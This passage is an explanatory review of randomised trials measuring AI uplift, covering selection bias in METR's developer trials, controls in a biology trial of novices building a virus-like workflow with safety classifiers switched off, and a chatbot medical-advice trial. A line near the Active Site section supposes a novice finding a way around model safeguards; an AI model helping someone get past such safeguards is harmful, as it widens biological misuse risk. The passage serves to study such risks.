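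| If AI would change the time on withheld tasks by | Average change over all tasks |
|---|---|
| −40% | −18.4% |
| −12%, as TFD estimates where developers forecast large savings | −7.2% |
| −4%, the same as on submitted tasks | −4.0% |
| +19%, the average in early 2025 | +5.2% |

These averages count every task equally. If the submitted tasks take 2 hours by hand and the withheld ones 20, the first row implies that total hours fall by about 35%, because the long tasks account for most of them.

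TFD also tried to estimate the effect of selection on the real data. It assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, that the missing tasks had the extra gain found on tasks with large forecast savings, and that the missing developers resembled the participant with the largest estimated gain, 25%. These assumptions give a speedup of about 20%. TFD deliberately chose values that favour a large speedup and says that the method cannot truly correct for selection. The estimate is mainly useful for showing that fairly extreme assumptions are needed to get from 6% to 20%. METR also thinks the bias is limited, because selection affects only a minority of developers and tasks.

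METR's argument supports a claim about the direction of the selection bias, but it does not make −4% a lower bound on the saving, because the estimate is also subject to chance. The interval for new developers runs from −15% to +9%, so if there was little selection and chance inflated the estimate, the true effect could be a saving of less than 4%, or even a slowdown.

The other objection is that the answer depends on which tasks are counted. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes the tasks people would do without AI from those they choose once they have it. In its example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and making four changes to a program, each taking an hour. AI doubles her speed on the program changes, so the same work now takes six hours, an uplift of 33%. She then uses her eight hours to write four documents and make eight changes, which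 would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. Under METR's simplifying assumptions, the increase in the value of her work lies between the two figures.

Some of the tasks withheld from the second trial were probably ones that people take on only because AI has made them quick. Leaving them out makes the trial understate the time saved on the developers' present mix of tasks. It may not understate the increase in the value of their work, since a task that nobody would have done by hand may not be worth the 20 hours it would have taken.

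METR is probably right that selection hid some of the speedup in the second trial, but how much is unknown, and the raw data alone don't establish that there was any speedup. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further than the original account and says the data suggest "material acceleration" from more recent models. That reading relies at least as much on the argument about selection and on interviews with developers as on the measured times.

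### Changing the design

METR proposes several remedies, but most of them reduce one kind of selection while making something else worse. In a shorter, more intensive experiment, perhaps with higher pay, developers would give up AI for days instead of months. More of them might agree and follow the rules, but they would have little time for large tasks. If the researchers set the tasks, developers cannot withhold any, though they can still refuse to join. But the experiment would then lose what made METR's first trial unusual, which is that people did work they actually wanted done.

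METR also considers randomising developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to keep particular tasks out of the study, but more people would probably refuse to take part, because every volunteer would risk losing AI altogether. The estimate would also become less precise, because it would compare some of the 57 developers with others who work at different speeds, instead of comparing each developer's work with and without AI.

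Randomly assigning only one task in five to be done without AI might be a better compromise, because taking part would burden developers much less. Assuming that times vary about equally in both conditions, the trial would need about 56% more tasks for the same precision. METR's trial would need 1,250 tasks instead of 800, with 250 done without AI instead of 400. If refusals were the main obstacle to recruitment, the larger trial could be worthwhile.

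The remaining proposals don't use randomised volunteers. METR wants to keep building automated tests of what agents can do alone. These tests require no recruitment, but they don't measure how people work with the agents. METR also wants to examine records of ordinary use. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used language models to judge how long engineers' AI-assisted output would have taken without AI. It regards the implied uplift as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

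METR's other alternative is to use questionnaires. Between February and April 2026 it surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported that AI made them a median of three times as fast. On three questions about the value of their work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. These figures are much larger than any in the two trials, but the respondents were estimating a comparison they had never observed, and METR's first trial had shown that such estimates can be badly wrong.

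The latest evidence comes from METR's investigation of AI research inside Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity gain does not translate directly into the same gain for the company. Neither the pace of a company's progress nor its employees' impressions can show whether −4% was too small for open-source developers in 2025.

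### When enthusiasts join

Selection can also exaggerate the benefits of AI. Enthusiasts tend to join trials that offer them a tool they don't have and to avoid trials that take away one they already use. Suppose AI cuts task time by 30% for the one developer in ten who is an enthusiast and by 5% for everybody else, so the population average is a 7.5% cut. If a trial offering free access recruits half of the enthusiasts and a tenth of the others, it will find a 13.9% cut. If a trial forbidding AI on half of the tasks recruits 2% of the enthusiasts and a tenth of the others, it will find a 5.5% cut. The developer population and the AI are the same in both trials, so the estimates differ only because of who volunteers.

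METR's first trial paid its 16 developers $150 an hour and gave 13 of them a subscription to Cursor Pro. Fewer than half of the 16 had used Cursor before, so some may have joined partly to try it, although the pay was surely the larger inducement.

In the later survey, only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and heavier users of AI reported larger gains. If heavy users were also more likely to respond, the survey exaggerates the typical gain. METR's own staff responded at a much higher rate and reported the smallest gains of any subgroup. METR suspects that its staff lowered their estimates because they knew about its earlier findings. The same pattern would appear if outsiders who gain little from AI rarely responded.

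Researchers who choose the tasks themselves can introduce a similar bias. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that AI companies train their models on work that is valuable and easy to check. Researchers look for tasks with the same properties, so they will tend to pick ones that models do unusually well, and this would raise the measured speedup.

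### What pay and wording do to the sample

Becker and colleagues expected hourly pay to have little effect on participants' behaviour "beyond encouraging them to participate in the study". But pay strongly affects who volunteers, because it determines how much inconvenience people will accept.

A hypothetical developer values her time at $100 an hour and plans to do two tasks whether or not she joins a trial. Each takes an hour with AI, but in the trial she has to do one of them by hand. She believes AI makes her twice as fast, so she expects to work three hours instead of two. If the trial pays $50 an hour, she expects to earn $150 and lose $100 worth of time, so she joins. Her colleague has the same tasks and values his time at the same rate, but believes AI makes him five times as fast. He expects to work six hours instead of two, earning $300 and losing $400 worth of time, so he declines.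 At $150 an hour he would expect to earn $900 and would accept.

Under these assumptions, a rate of $50 excludes everyone who thinks AI makes them more than three times as fast, while a rate of $150 excludes nobody for that reason. METR attributes the increased selection in its second trial mainly to developers' rising expectations and partly to the lower pay. Since both changed between the two trials, the data cannot show how much each contributed.

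Researchers could estimate how AI affects more reluctant people by randomising the pay they offer. Suppose they offer $50 an hour to a random half of their contacts, of whom 20% join and work 4% faster with AI on average. They offer $150 to the other half, of whom 40% join and work 10% faster. If everyone who would accept $50 would also accept $150, half of those who join for $150 would also have joined for $50. Provided that the higher pay doesn't itself change how people work, that half should average a 4% gain, so the more reluctant half must average 16%. The experiment wouldn't show how AI affects the 60% who would refuse both offers.

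The wording of an invitation also affects who volunteers. In its first advertisement, METR sought engineers to "test the effectiveness of AI software engineering tools" and suggested that they might like to know whether AI really speeds them up. It warned that they might have to work without language models on some tasks, though it didn't expect this to hinder them much. Developers who had no interest in AI, or who already depended on it, had less reason to reply than those who were curious about it. METR also searched specifically for projects tagged with terms such as "ai" and "llm", so people who build AI software were probably more likely to hear about the trial.

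A neutral invitation to a study of how developers work might draw a broader group. The researchers would still have to explain the rule about AI before anyone consented, and some people would leave at that point. But if the researchers asked a few questions first, they would know something about the people who left.

### What to record about people and tasks that drop out

A useful record begins with how many people the researchers contacted and how many replied, qualified, consented, started and finished. Without the early numbers, nobody can estimate p. METR's first trial received 51 expressions of interest and had 16 participants, but it is harder to establish how many people saw the advertisement and ignored it, as is usually the case with public posts.

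The later stages need separate counts for each condition because losses after assignment threaten internal validity. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports such counts for its second experiment. Of the 1,555 people recruited, 144 failed attention and bot checks, 60 left before random assignment and 135 left after it, so the final sample was 1,216. Losses after assignment were 7.9% in the control group and 10.3% and 11.6% in the two groups that received warnings. The researchers tested these differences, and the largest had a p-value of 0.064, so it may not be due to chance.

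The reasons people leave a trial also matter. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a coding trial, reports that in one group of 80 people who delivered no valid work, 51 never started, 20 never submitted a valid solution and nine actively dropped out. People who never started may have been busy, but those who tried and failed provide information about performance, and leaving them out of the analysis can make a condition look better than it was.

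Researchers sometimes exclude participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends setting the exclusion criteria in advance and lists knowledge tests and minimum performance levels as options. But a trial that excludes people who fail a programming test can't show how AI affects weak programmers, so researchers should report how many people each criterion excluded.

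Age and job title are easy to collect from people who decline, but may have little to do with the effect of AI. Researchers learn more by asking how many hours a week these people use AI, for what kind of work, and how much time they think it saves them. Researchers should also ask why they declined and whether higher pay or a shorter study would have changed their minds. Many people won't answer, so the questions should be few and come early, ideally on the form where people first express interest. A company can take some of the answers from its own records. With this information researchers can reweight the volunteers or put bounds on the population effect, although neither method recovers information that wasn't recorded.

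Researchers who randomise tasks need the same information about tasks. Before randomisation, each developer could list everything she expects to work on, forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and mark the tasks she wants to keep out of the trial. METR already collected such forecasts for the tasks that developers submitted. Collecting them for withheld tasks too would show how many there were and whether developers expected AI to save more time on them than on the submitted ones. For unfinished tasks, researchers should record the hours already spent, which set a minimum for the total time.

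Researchers could also measure some of the withheld work directly. If developers hold back 200 tasks, the researchers could pick 20 at random and offer a large bonus for including them in the coin flip. Twenty tasks would give only a rough estimate, and some developers would still refuse. But the researchers would then have at least a few measured times for estimating the effect on withheld tasks, which in the invented example moved the average anywhere from −18.4% to +5.2%.

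## Controlling and monitoring the use of AI

After randomly assigning volunteers to groups, researchers still have to make the groups differ as planned. Treatment fidelity is how closely what participants receive and do matches their assigned condition. It suffers when people in the AI group ignore the AI or people in the comparison group use it. Researchers have several controls against this, but most make a trial less like ordinary use.

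One laboratory trial used nearly all of these controls. METR (2026) reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Most earlier studies of biological misuse had tested only written plans, so nobody knew how much such a model would help a novice at a laboratory bench. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, therefore gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt a series of laboratory tasks. About half had AI models and the internet, and the rest had the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial's controls in unusual detail.

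### Fixing the model and training its users

The treatment in an AI trial is usually more than a model. Paskov and colleagues point out that it often includes safety filters, added tools and the developer's standing instructions to the model, and that the developer can change any of these without telling anyone. One of their interviewees, who was planning a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests even though its name had not changed, and the team could no longer get the earlier version.

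Suppose an AI system raises success by 12 percentage points in the first half of a trial and, after an update, by 4 points in the second half. The trial's overall estimate would be about 8 points, which is wrong for both versions. If everybody in the AI group gets the update at once, the comparison is still fair, but it measures the effect of access to a changing product. If some of them get it weeks early, members of the same group receive different treatments at the same time, which Paskov and colleagues count as a threat to internal validity.

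A developer can keep a model from changing during a study by guaranteeing one version throughout or by giving researchers access to a stored copy. The study's estimate then applies to an identifiable model. However, ordinary users still get updates, so in a long trial the frozen model falls behind the one they use.

Active Site gave participants new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind during its trial. GPT-5 arrived on 7 August 2025, the 28th of the trial's 39 days, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, the 35th. The comparison with the internet group was still fair, but it tested a mixture of models, and only the older ones were available for most of the trial. METR suggests that researchers could run a continuous trial and recruit new participants as new models come out. Each wave would need its own comparison group, because people's skills and the websites they rely on change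 too.

Training can reduce differences in users' familiarity with AI. Before random assignment, everyone in the Active Site trial had a four-hour introduction to AI models, which covered how to write requests, submit images and documents, and deal with false answers. It used general examples, not ones from the laboratory tasks. Without such training, a poor result might show only that participants had never used the tool. Training everyone before assignment also means that anyone who drops out because of the training does so before the groups are formed, and so doesn't unbalance them.

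Four hours of training is more than many people get before they start using a chatbot, but much less practice than a determined person could get in a few months. The same training can therefore make an estimate too high if the target population is casual users and too low if it is determined ones.

### Blocking AI for the comparison group

To prevent contamination, Active Site lent every participant a laptop and a phone. For the internet group, it blocked every AI tool it knew of on the devices and the network, including the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. An ordinary person searching the internet would see those summaries, so the study's baseline was a kind of internet that few people now use.

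Active Site also restricted help from other people. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them, and they could not use email or messaging services. This stopped them from getting an expert to solve the problem, which a real novice might well try.

Blocking a website does not stop participants from talking to each other, so AI can still affect the comparison group indirectly, for example when someone in the AI group passes on a useful tip. Paskov and colleagues call this spillover and distinguish it from contamination. Active Site's two groups worked in separate rooms. Other researchers schedule the groups at different times or recruit people who are unlikely to meet.

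Both problems usually make the AI look less useful than it is. Suppose 30% of people succeed without AI and 50% succeed with it. If a fifth of the comparison group secretly uses the AI and succeeds at the 50% rate, that group's overall success rate rises to 34%, and the measured difference falls from 20 points to 16.

### Logging use, checking attendance and asking about violations

Software on the supplied devices recorded which applications and websites participants used and for how long, and Active Site also collected their chats and searches. Such records show whether the AI group used the AI, but they can have gaps. Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, an obvious way to get advice on a failing experiment. However, they could not export files from Anthropic's Claude, so the count covers only the other two companies' models, and the true share may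 be lower.

Participants spent about 20 hours a week in the laboratory, and the software could not record what they did on their own phones at home. The rules forbade studying for the tasks outside the sessions. To check for violations, Active Site asked members of the internet group, when they finished or left, whether they had used an AI tool during the study. Of the 76, 65 answered never, two said once, two said occasionally (in up to a quarter of sessions), and seven gave no answer. Excluding the four who admitted using AI changed none of the conclusions. If all seven who gave no answer had also used it, 14% of the group would have used AI, and the figure could be higher if some of the 65 did not tell the truth.

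Some of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommend an amnesty after the study, when participants can admit violations without penalty and researchers can exclude their data. An amnesty should produce more honest answers, but excluding the people who confess could bias the result. They may differ from other participants in ability or persistence, and the people in the AI group who would have cheated in the comparison group stay in the data. Researchers can instead use the answers to estimate how common AI use was in the comparison group, and adjust the result for it.

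Attendance checks make sure that a group didn't do worse simply because it spent less time on the work. Active Site counted a session only if the participant was present for at least 90% of its four hours. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, no doubt partly because they received hourly pay and a bonus for staying to the end. Outside a trial, many people would have given up on such difficult work, so the result measures AI's effect on novices who persist.

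### Expectations and the effect of being watched

An expectancy effect is a change in performance caused by what people believe about a treatment. Participants in the Active Site trial knew whether they had AI. A novice without it might become discouraged, which would make the benefit of AI look larger than it is, or work harder to prove a point, which would make it look smaller.

Active Site could at least hide participants' group assignments from the people who judged the results. Participants handed in samples under code names to two couriers who took no part in the assessment, and staff mixed the samples from both groups before testing them. This prevents biased scoring but doesn't affect how hard participants try.

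The internet group showed little sign of discouragement. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, and nearly equal numbers (12 of 76 and 13 of 77) fell short of the attendance requirement. Between the second and eighth weeks, however, the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the AI group became less convinced that it was helping, which suggests that people are poor at predicting how much a tool they can't use would help them.

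Participants may also behave differently because they know that researchers are watching, which is often called the Hawthorne effect. They may work more carefully or obey rules that they would normally ignore. If this raises success by the same number of points in both groups, the difference between the groups stays the same. But logging can also change how people use the AI. A novice may avoid asking a basic question if a researcher will read it, and so get less from the AI than she would in private. Researchers could estimate this effect by telling a random half of the AI group that nobody will read their chats during the study, provided that this is true.

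### Intention-to-treat, complier and per-protocol effects

Even with good controls, participants' AI use seldom matches their assignment exactly. Suppose that 60% of the AI group uses the AI, 10% of the comparison group also uses it, and the success rate is 6 percentage points higher in the AI group.

The intention-to-treat effect is the difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not participants complied. Here it is 6 points. It preserves the random comparison and is the right number for an organisation that plans to offer people the AI and expects similar uptake.

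The complier effect is the average effect of use on people who use the AI when assigned it and not otherwise. Since the groups are alike on average, about 10% of each group would use the AI whatever their assignment. Another 40% do not use it even when assigned it. Only the remaining 50% change their behaviour because of the assignment. If assignment makes no difference to the results of the other half, these people must account for the whole 6 points:

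Complier effect = 6 / (0.6 − 0.1) = 12 points

A per-protocol analysis compares only the participants who followed the study's rules. It can be badly wrong about the effect of using AI, even though it seems to measure that effect more directly. The figures below are invented to fit the example, with 1,000 people in each group.

| Kind of participant | Number in each group | Succeed in AI group | Succeed in comparison group |
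|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI whatever the assignment | 100 | 60% | 60% |
| Uses AI only if assigned it | 500 | 42% | 30% |
| Never uses AI | 400 | 20% | 20% |

In the AI group 350 people succeed and in the comparison group 290, a difference of 6 points. A per-protocol analysis drops the 400 people in the AI group who never used the AI and the 100 in the comparison group who used it. Of the 600 left in the AI group, 270 succeed (45%), and of the 900 left in the comparison group, 230 succeed (25.6%). The difference is now 19.4 points, although the AI adds only 12 points for the people whose use depended on the assignment. The analysis removes the weakest participants, who never use AI in this example, from the AI group but keeps them in the comparison group.

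The complier calculation avoids this error because it uses everyone's data, but it requires other assumptions. Assignment must be random and must change how many people use the AI. It must affect success only through use, which would be false if being in the AI group raised people's confidence or if only that group received useful training. There must be no one who would avoid the AI when assigned it and seek it out when not. One person's use must not affect another's result, so spillovers are a problem here too. "Use" must also mean roughly the same thing for everyone, but the 60% includes both people who opened a chatbot once and people who relied on it every day.

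Even if all of this holds, an employer who made everyone use the AI might not see a gain of 12 points. Suppose the AI would add 2 points for the people who avoid it and adds 20 for those who use it regardless. The average effect of use would then be 0.5 × 12 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 8.8 points. If the avoiders would instead lose 5 points, perhaps because the AI distracts them, the average would be 6. We cannot tell from the trial which figure is right, because neither the avoiders nor the constant users changed their behaviour. Requiring people to use the AI may also change how they use it, since someone who has to consult a chatbot can ignore its answers.

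### What the Active Site trial found

Most of Active Site's participants were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields. None had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. They worked alone on five tasks, with no instruction apart from safety training. The tasks were pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA measurement, which together model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site chose materials that don't cause disease. The AI models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

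The trial's main outcome, chosen beforehand, was the share of participants who completed the three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production).

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, everyone randomised | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Cell culture, everyone randomised | 68.8% (53 of 77) | 55.3% (42 of 76) | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
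| Cell culture, per protocol | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 17.2 (1.5 to 31.8) |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, so the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, based partly on simulations from a pilot. They calculate that, at the 6.6% completion rate observed in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to about 12%. The result is therefore compatible with AI making no difference and with AI nearly doubling the completion rate. It is strong evidence against the gain of more than 20 points that the researchers had planned for, since the interval ends at 6.9.

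Other measures mostly favoured the AI group. Its success rate was higher on four of the five tasks, though no single-task difference was statistically significant among everyone randomised. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. After seeing the data, the researchers combined the tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a positive trend, which seems fair.

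Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. Participants had to complete each step of a task before reaching the next, so an early lead in a task can show up at every later step. The 21 comparisons are therefore not independent pieces of evidence.

### Why the per-protocol result is weaker

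The cell culture result is statistically significant only in the per-protocol analysis, where the p-value is 0.025 instead of 0.059. This analysis covers the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or, under the trial's rules, would have qualified by completing all five tasks early. It excludes 25 people who left or missed too many sessions.

Random assignment made the full groups of 77 and 76 comparable, but access to AI could then have influenced attendance. Perhaps AI kept some struggling novices interested, while struggling novices without it dropped out. The per-protocol AI group would then contain more weak participants, and the comparison would understate the benefit. If bad advice from the AI instead drove weak participants out, the comparison would overstate the benefit. The two groups lost nearly the same proportion of people, which is reassuring, but the people who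 left may still have differed between the groups.

The larger percentage-point difference in the per-protocol analysis also adds less new information than it might seem to, because it comes mainly from the groups being smaller. The AI group had 11 more successes than the internet group in both analyses (53 against 42 in the full analysis and 51 against 40 in the per-protocol analysis). The per-protocol analysis excluded from each group two people who had succeeded and ten or eleven who had not.

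Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which count only chance results that favour AI. Conventional two-sided tests would roughly double them. The researchers also tested four individual tasks as secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect and the four results were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 could be nearly one in five. The intention-to-treat estimate of 13.6 points is better evidence, and it suggests but does not establish a benefit in cell culture.

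The per-protocol analysis does not show the effect of using AI, because it selected people by attendance, but the complier calculation comes closer. Two members of the AI group left within 48 hours without opening the models, so 75 of 77 used AI at least once. In the internet group, four of 76 said they had used it. Dividing 13.6 points by the difference between those shares gives 14.7 points. If the seven people in that group who gave no answer had also used AI, the figure would be 16.4. These adjustments are small compared with the uncertainty about the 13.6.

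They also treat everyone who used AI as having received the same treatment, although use varied widely. Members of the AI group sent 23 requests a day on average, but the total amount of text over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (units of text, each about three-quarters of an English word). Heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture, and Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship in which more use brings more success. The evidence is weak because nobody randomised how much people used the AI. Novices whose cells kept dying may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit.

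### What forecasters expected

While the trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict its main result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| | Complete the core tasks, internet only | Complete the core tasks with AI |
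|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result in both groups, mostly because they greatly overestimated what novices could do without AI. Their medians imply a smaller proportional gain from AI than those of the superforecasters, who expected success to double. There were only 17 virologists, so the differences between the kinds of forecaster could partly be due to chance. But all three kinds had medians that were too high, both with AI and without it, which is harder to dismiss as chance. This shows how little anyone could infer from models' scores on written tests about how novices would perform in a laboratory.

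Sixty-five of the forecasters answered a second survey after learning the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the probability of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated with newer models in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

Nobody appears to have published such a repeat yet, and the models in the trial are now more than a year old. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year. The post argues that finding people who can run such a study is a bigger obstacle than money, and that adding another model would be straightforward once a study has its participants.

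### Whether a real novice would gain more or less

Hong and colleagues warn that their result does not estimate the worst case. Some features of the trial probably made AI look more useful than it would be to a novice outside a study, and others probably made it look less useful.

| Feature | Probable effect on the estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifiers off | Raises it | Someone using an ordinary commercial model would meet refusals |
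| Four hours of AI training | Raises it | Many novices would start with none |
| No advice from other people, in either group | Raises it | AI could replace help that a real novice might get by email |
| Models from mid-2025 | Lowers it, for a novice today | Newer models are more capable |
| Eight weeks, with AI only during sessions | Lowers it | A persistent novice could learn to use AI better over many months |
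| No AI tools built for biology | Lowers it | Such tools make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences |
| Some AI use in the internet group | Lowers it slightly | It narrows the difference between the groups |
| Laboratory and materials supplied | Unclear | AI might help a novice to obtain them, or the novice might fail at that stage with or without AI |
| Hourly pay | Unclear | It keeps people working who would have given up, but it does not give them an attacker's determination |

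Nobody has measured these effects, so adding them up would be guesswork. METR likewise writes in its post that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what happens outside them, though it stresses the danger of underestimating. The answer depends on the novice. The trial probably overstated the help available to somebody who used a commercial chatbot in the summer of 2025 with its safeguards on. It probably understated what a patient person could get from current models after a year of practice, especially if she found a way around the safeguards.

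### Describing behaviour instead of testing an effect

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran a much smaller study before Active Site published its results. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, concluded from it that researchers should mostly stop testing for a single effect.

Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory took part in a randomised trial. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Each had up to two attempts at a three-day task of making bacteria produce a particular protein. Four of the five with AI finished all three days, compared with three of the five without it. A final chemical test confirmed the protein for three of those with AI and two of those without it. If AI made no difference, a split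 in completions at least as favourable to the AI group as four to three would still occur by chance half the time.

The study also had low treatment fidelity by design. When participants in either group got stuck, an expert offered them help, which could include writing a request to the AI. This let more people attempt the later stages, so the researchers saw more of the process. But the study therefore compared AI plus an expert with the internet plus an expert, and the expert may have given the internet group the same advice that the AI group needed the AI for. Romero-Severson and colleagues caution against treating the control group's success as typical.

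Most of the lessons came from watching volunteers use the models. In preliminary sessions, an earlier version of ChatGPT with video and voice features repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers found these features distracting and went back to text. The o1 model seemed to fix the red-button problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. Measuring only the success rate would have missed these problems. A developer could use such observations to make a model more helpful to students, or to decide which questions about equipment it should refuse.

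Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a formal test does not make sense because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They recommend dividing a task into segments that participants can attempt even after failing an earlier one, and recording the number and type of mistakes in each. They also recommend treating observers' accounts as being as important as the numbers. They would isolate participants from one another when the concern is a lone attacker, but let them work together when it is a group.

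Their advice is sensible for a study of ten people, which could detect only a very large effect, but it goes too far as a general argument. Differences in aptitude are a reason to randomise, since random assignment stops them from favouring either group on average, and a larger sample reduces the remaining error. Their alternative way of choosing a sample size is also less sound than a power calculation. They suggest about 100 people in the AI group if a dedicated attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, reasoning that researchers want to detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. But the chance of giving up differs from the chance of succeeding, and even if both were 1%, a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including at least one success.

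Active Site's records show how descriptive evidence can add to a randomised comparison. In molecular cloning, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Members of the AI group requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but were no quicker to request the right ones. More than 80% of the internet group also failed at this task. An observer who saw only the AI group might have blamed the AI for most of that group's failures.

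## Choosing tasks, outcomes and study length, including for harms to users

The novices in the Active Site trial worked with real cells and pipettes. Studies of medical advice or emotional support are seldom as realistic, because researchers cannot cause haemorrhages or despair in participants. They use written cases instead of illnesses, questionnaire scores instead of breakdowns, and a month instead of several years. Even a study with a well-chosen sample can mislead if one of these substitutes behaves differently from what it replaces.

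### Medical advice on ten written cases

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. They recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched each group to the country's demographics. Three doctors wrote ten cases, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case.

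The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a comparison group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. For up to two cases each, participants named the conditions they had considered and chose a course of action, which gave 600 answers per group. The researchers also gave the cases directly to the models.

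| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | under about 48% | no significant difference from people using the models |

The 48% is calculated from the published odds ratio. Bean and colleagues report that the comparison group's odds of naming a relevant condition (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times those of people using the models (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If people using the models succeeded 34.5% of the time, the comparison group succeeded about 48% of the time.

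In a summary for the public, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off not using chatbots. Their results on naming conditions support that, but their results on choosing what to do don't, and that choice affects a patient's safety more directly. A more cautious conclusion is that these models made people worse at naming the conditions behind their symptoms and no better at deciding what to do about them.

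The conversation records show where the models' accuracy was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the whole case. Participants often left out necessary information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and in nine of those the participant never supplied more. Participants also chose little better than at random among the models' suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, while 39% of the conditions in participants' answers were correct.

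### Why simulated users did not predict the result

Researchers can replace volunteers with a language model that plays the patient, which is much cheaper. Bean and colleagues gave simulated patients the same ten cases and the same three models to consult, in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the best course of action 57.3% of the time, considerably better than the human volunteers.

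The simulation couldn't show which cases people would find hard, which it could have done if it had been too optimistic by a constant amount. For each model, the researchers fitted a line relating people's accuracy on a case to the simulated patients' accuracy on it. A slope of 1 would mean that the two rose together point for point. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action, and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, which means no useful relationship for the latter.

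The simulated patients also varied far less than people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten simulated patients chose the best course of action or none did. Several people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one seems to have withheld information to test the chatbot. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A model playing a patient probably passes on most of the written case in clear language and accepts sensible advice. If so, the simulation omits the decisions that people got wrong, about what to say and what to believe.

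Scores on examination questions were also a poor guide to how well people did with a model's help. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions from MedQA, a standard test of medical knowledge, on the conditions relevant to their cases. In several instances, a model correctly answered over 80% of the questions on a case's conditions, but fewer than 20% of the people who used that model answered the case correctly.

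### What acting out an illness leaves out

In one case, the participant imagines being a 20-year-old student who develops a severe headache at the cinema. The doctors who wrote the case had already chosen the important facts and put them into words. A real patient has to notice that the headache came on suddenly and realise that this is worth mentioning, and may be in too much pain to type. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their cases leave out the urgency and stress of a real emergency.

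A real patient has some advantages too. She knows her own medical history, can check whether her neck is stiff if the chatbot asks, and has a stronger motive to get the answer right than a participant paid £2.25. She has also chosen to consult a chatbot, probably one she knows how to use. Nobody has measured these differences, so the trial could have overstated or understated how useful the models are to patients. Trials in working clinics avoid this problem because patients there bring their own complaints.

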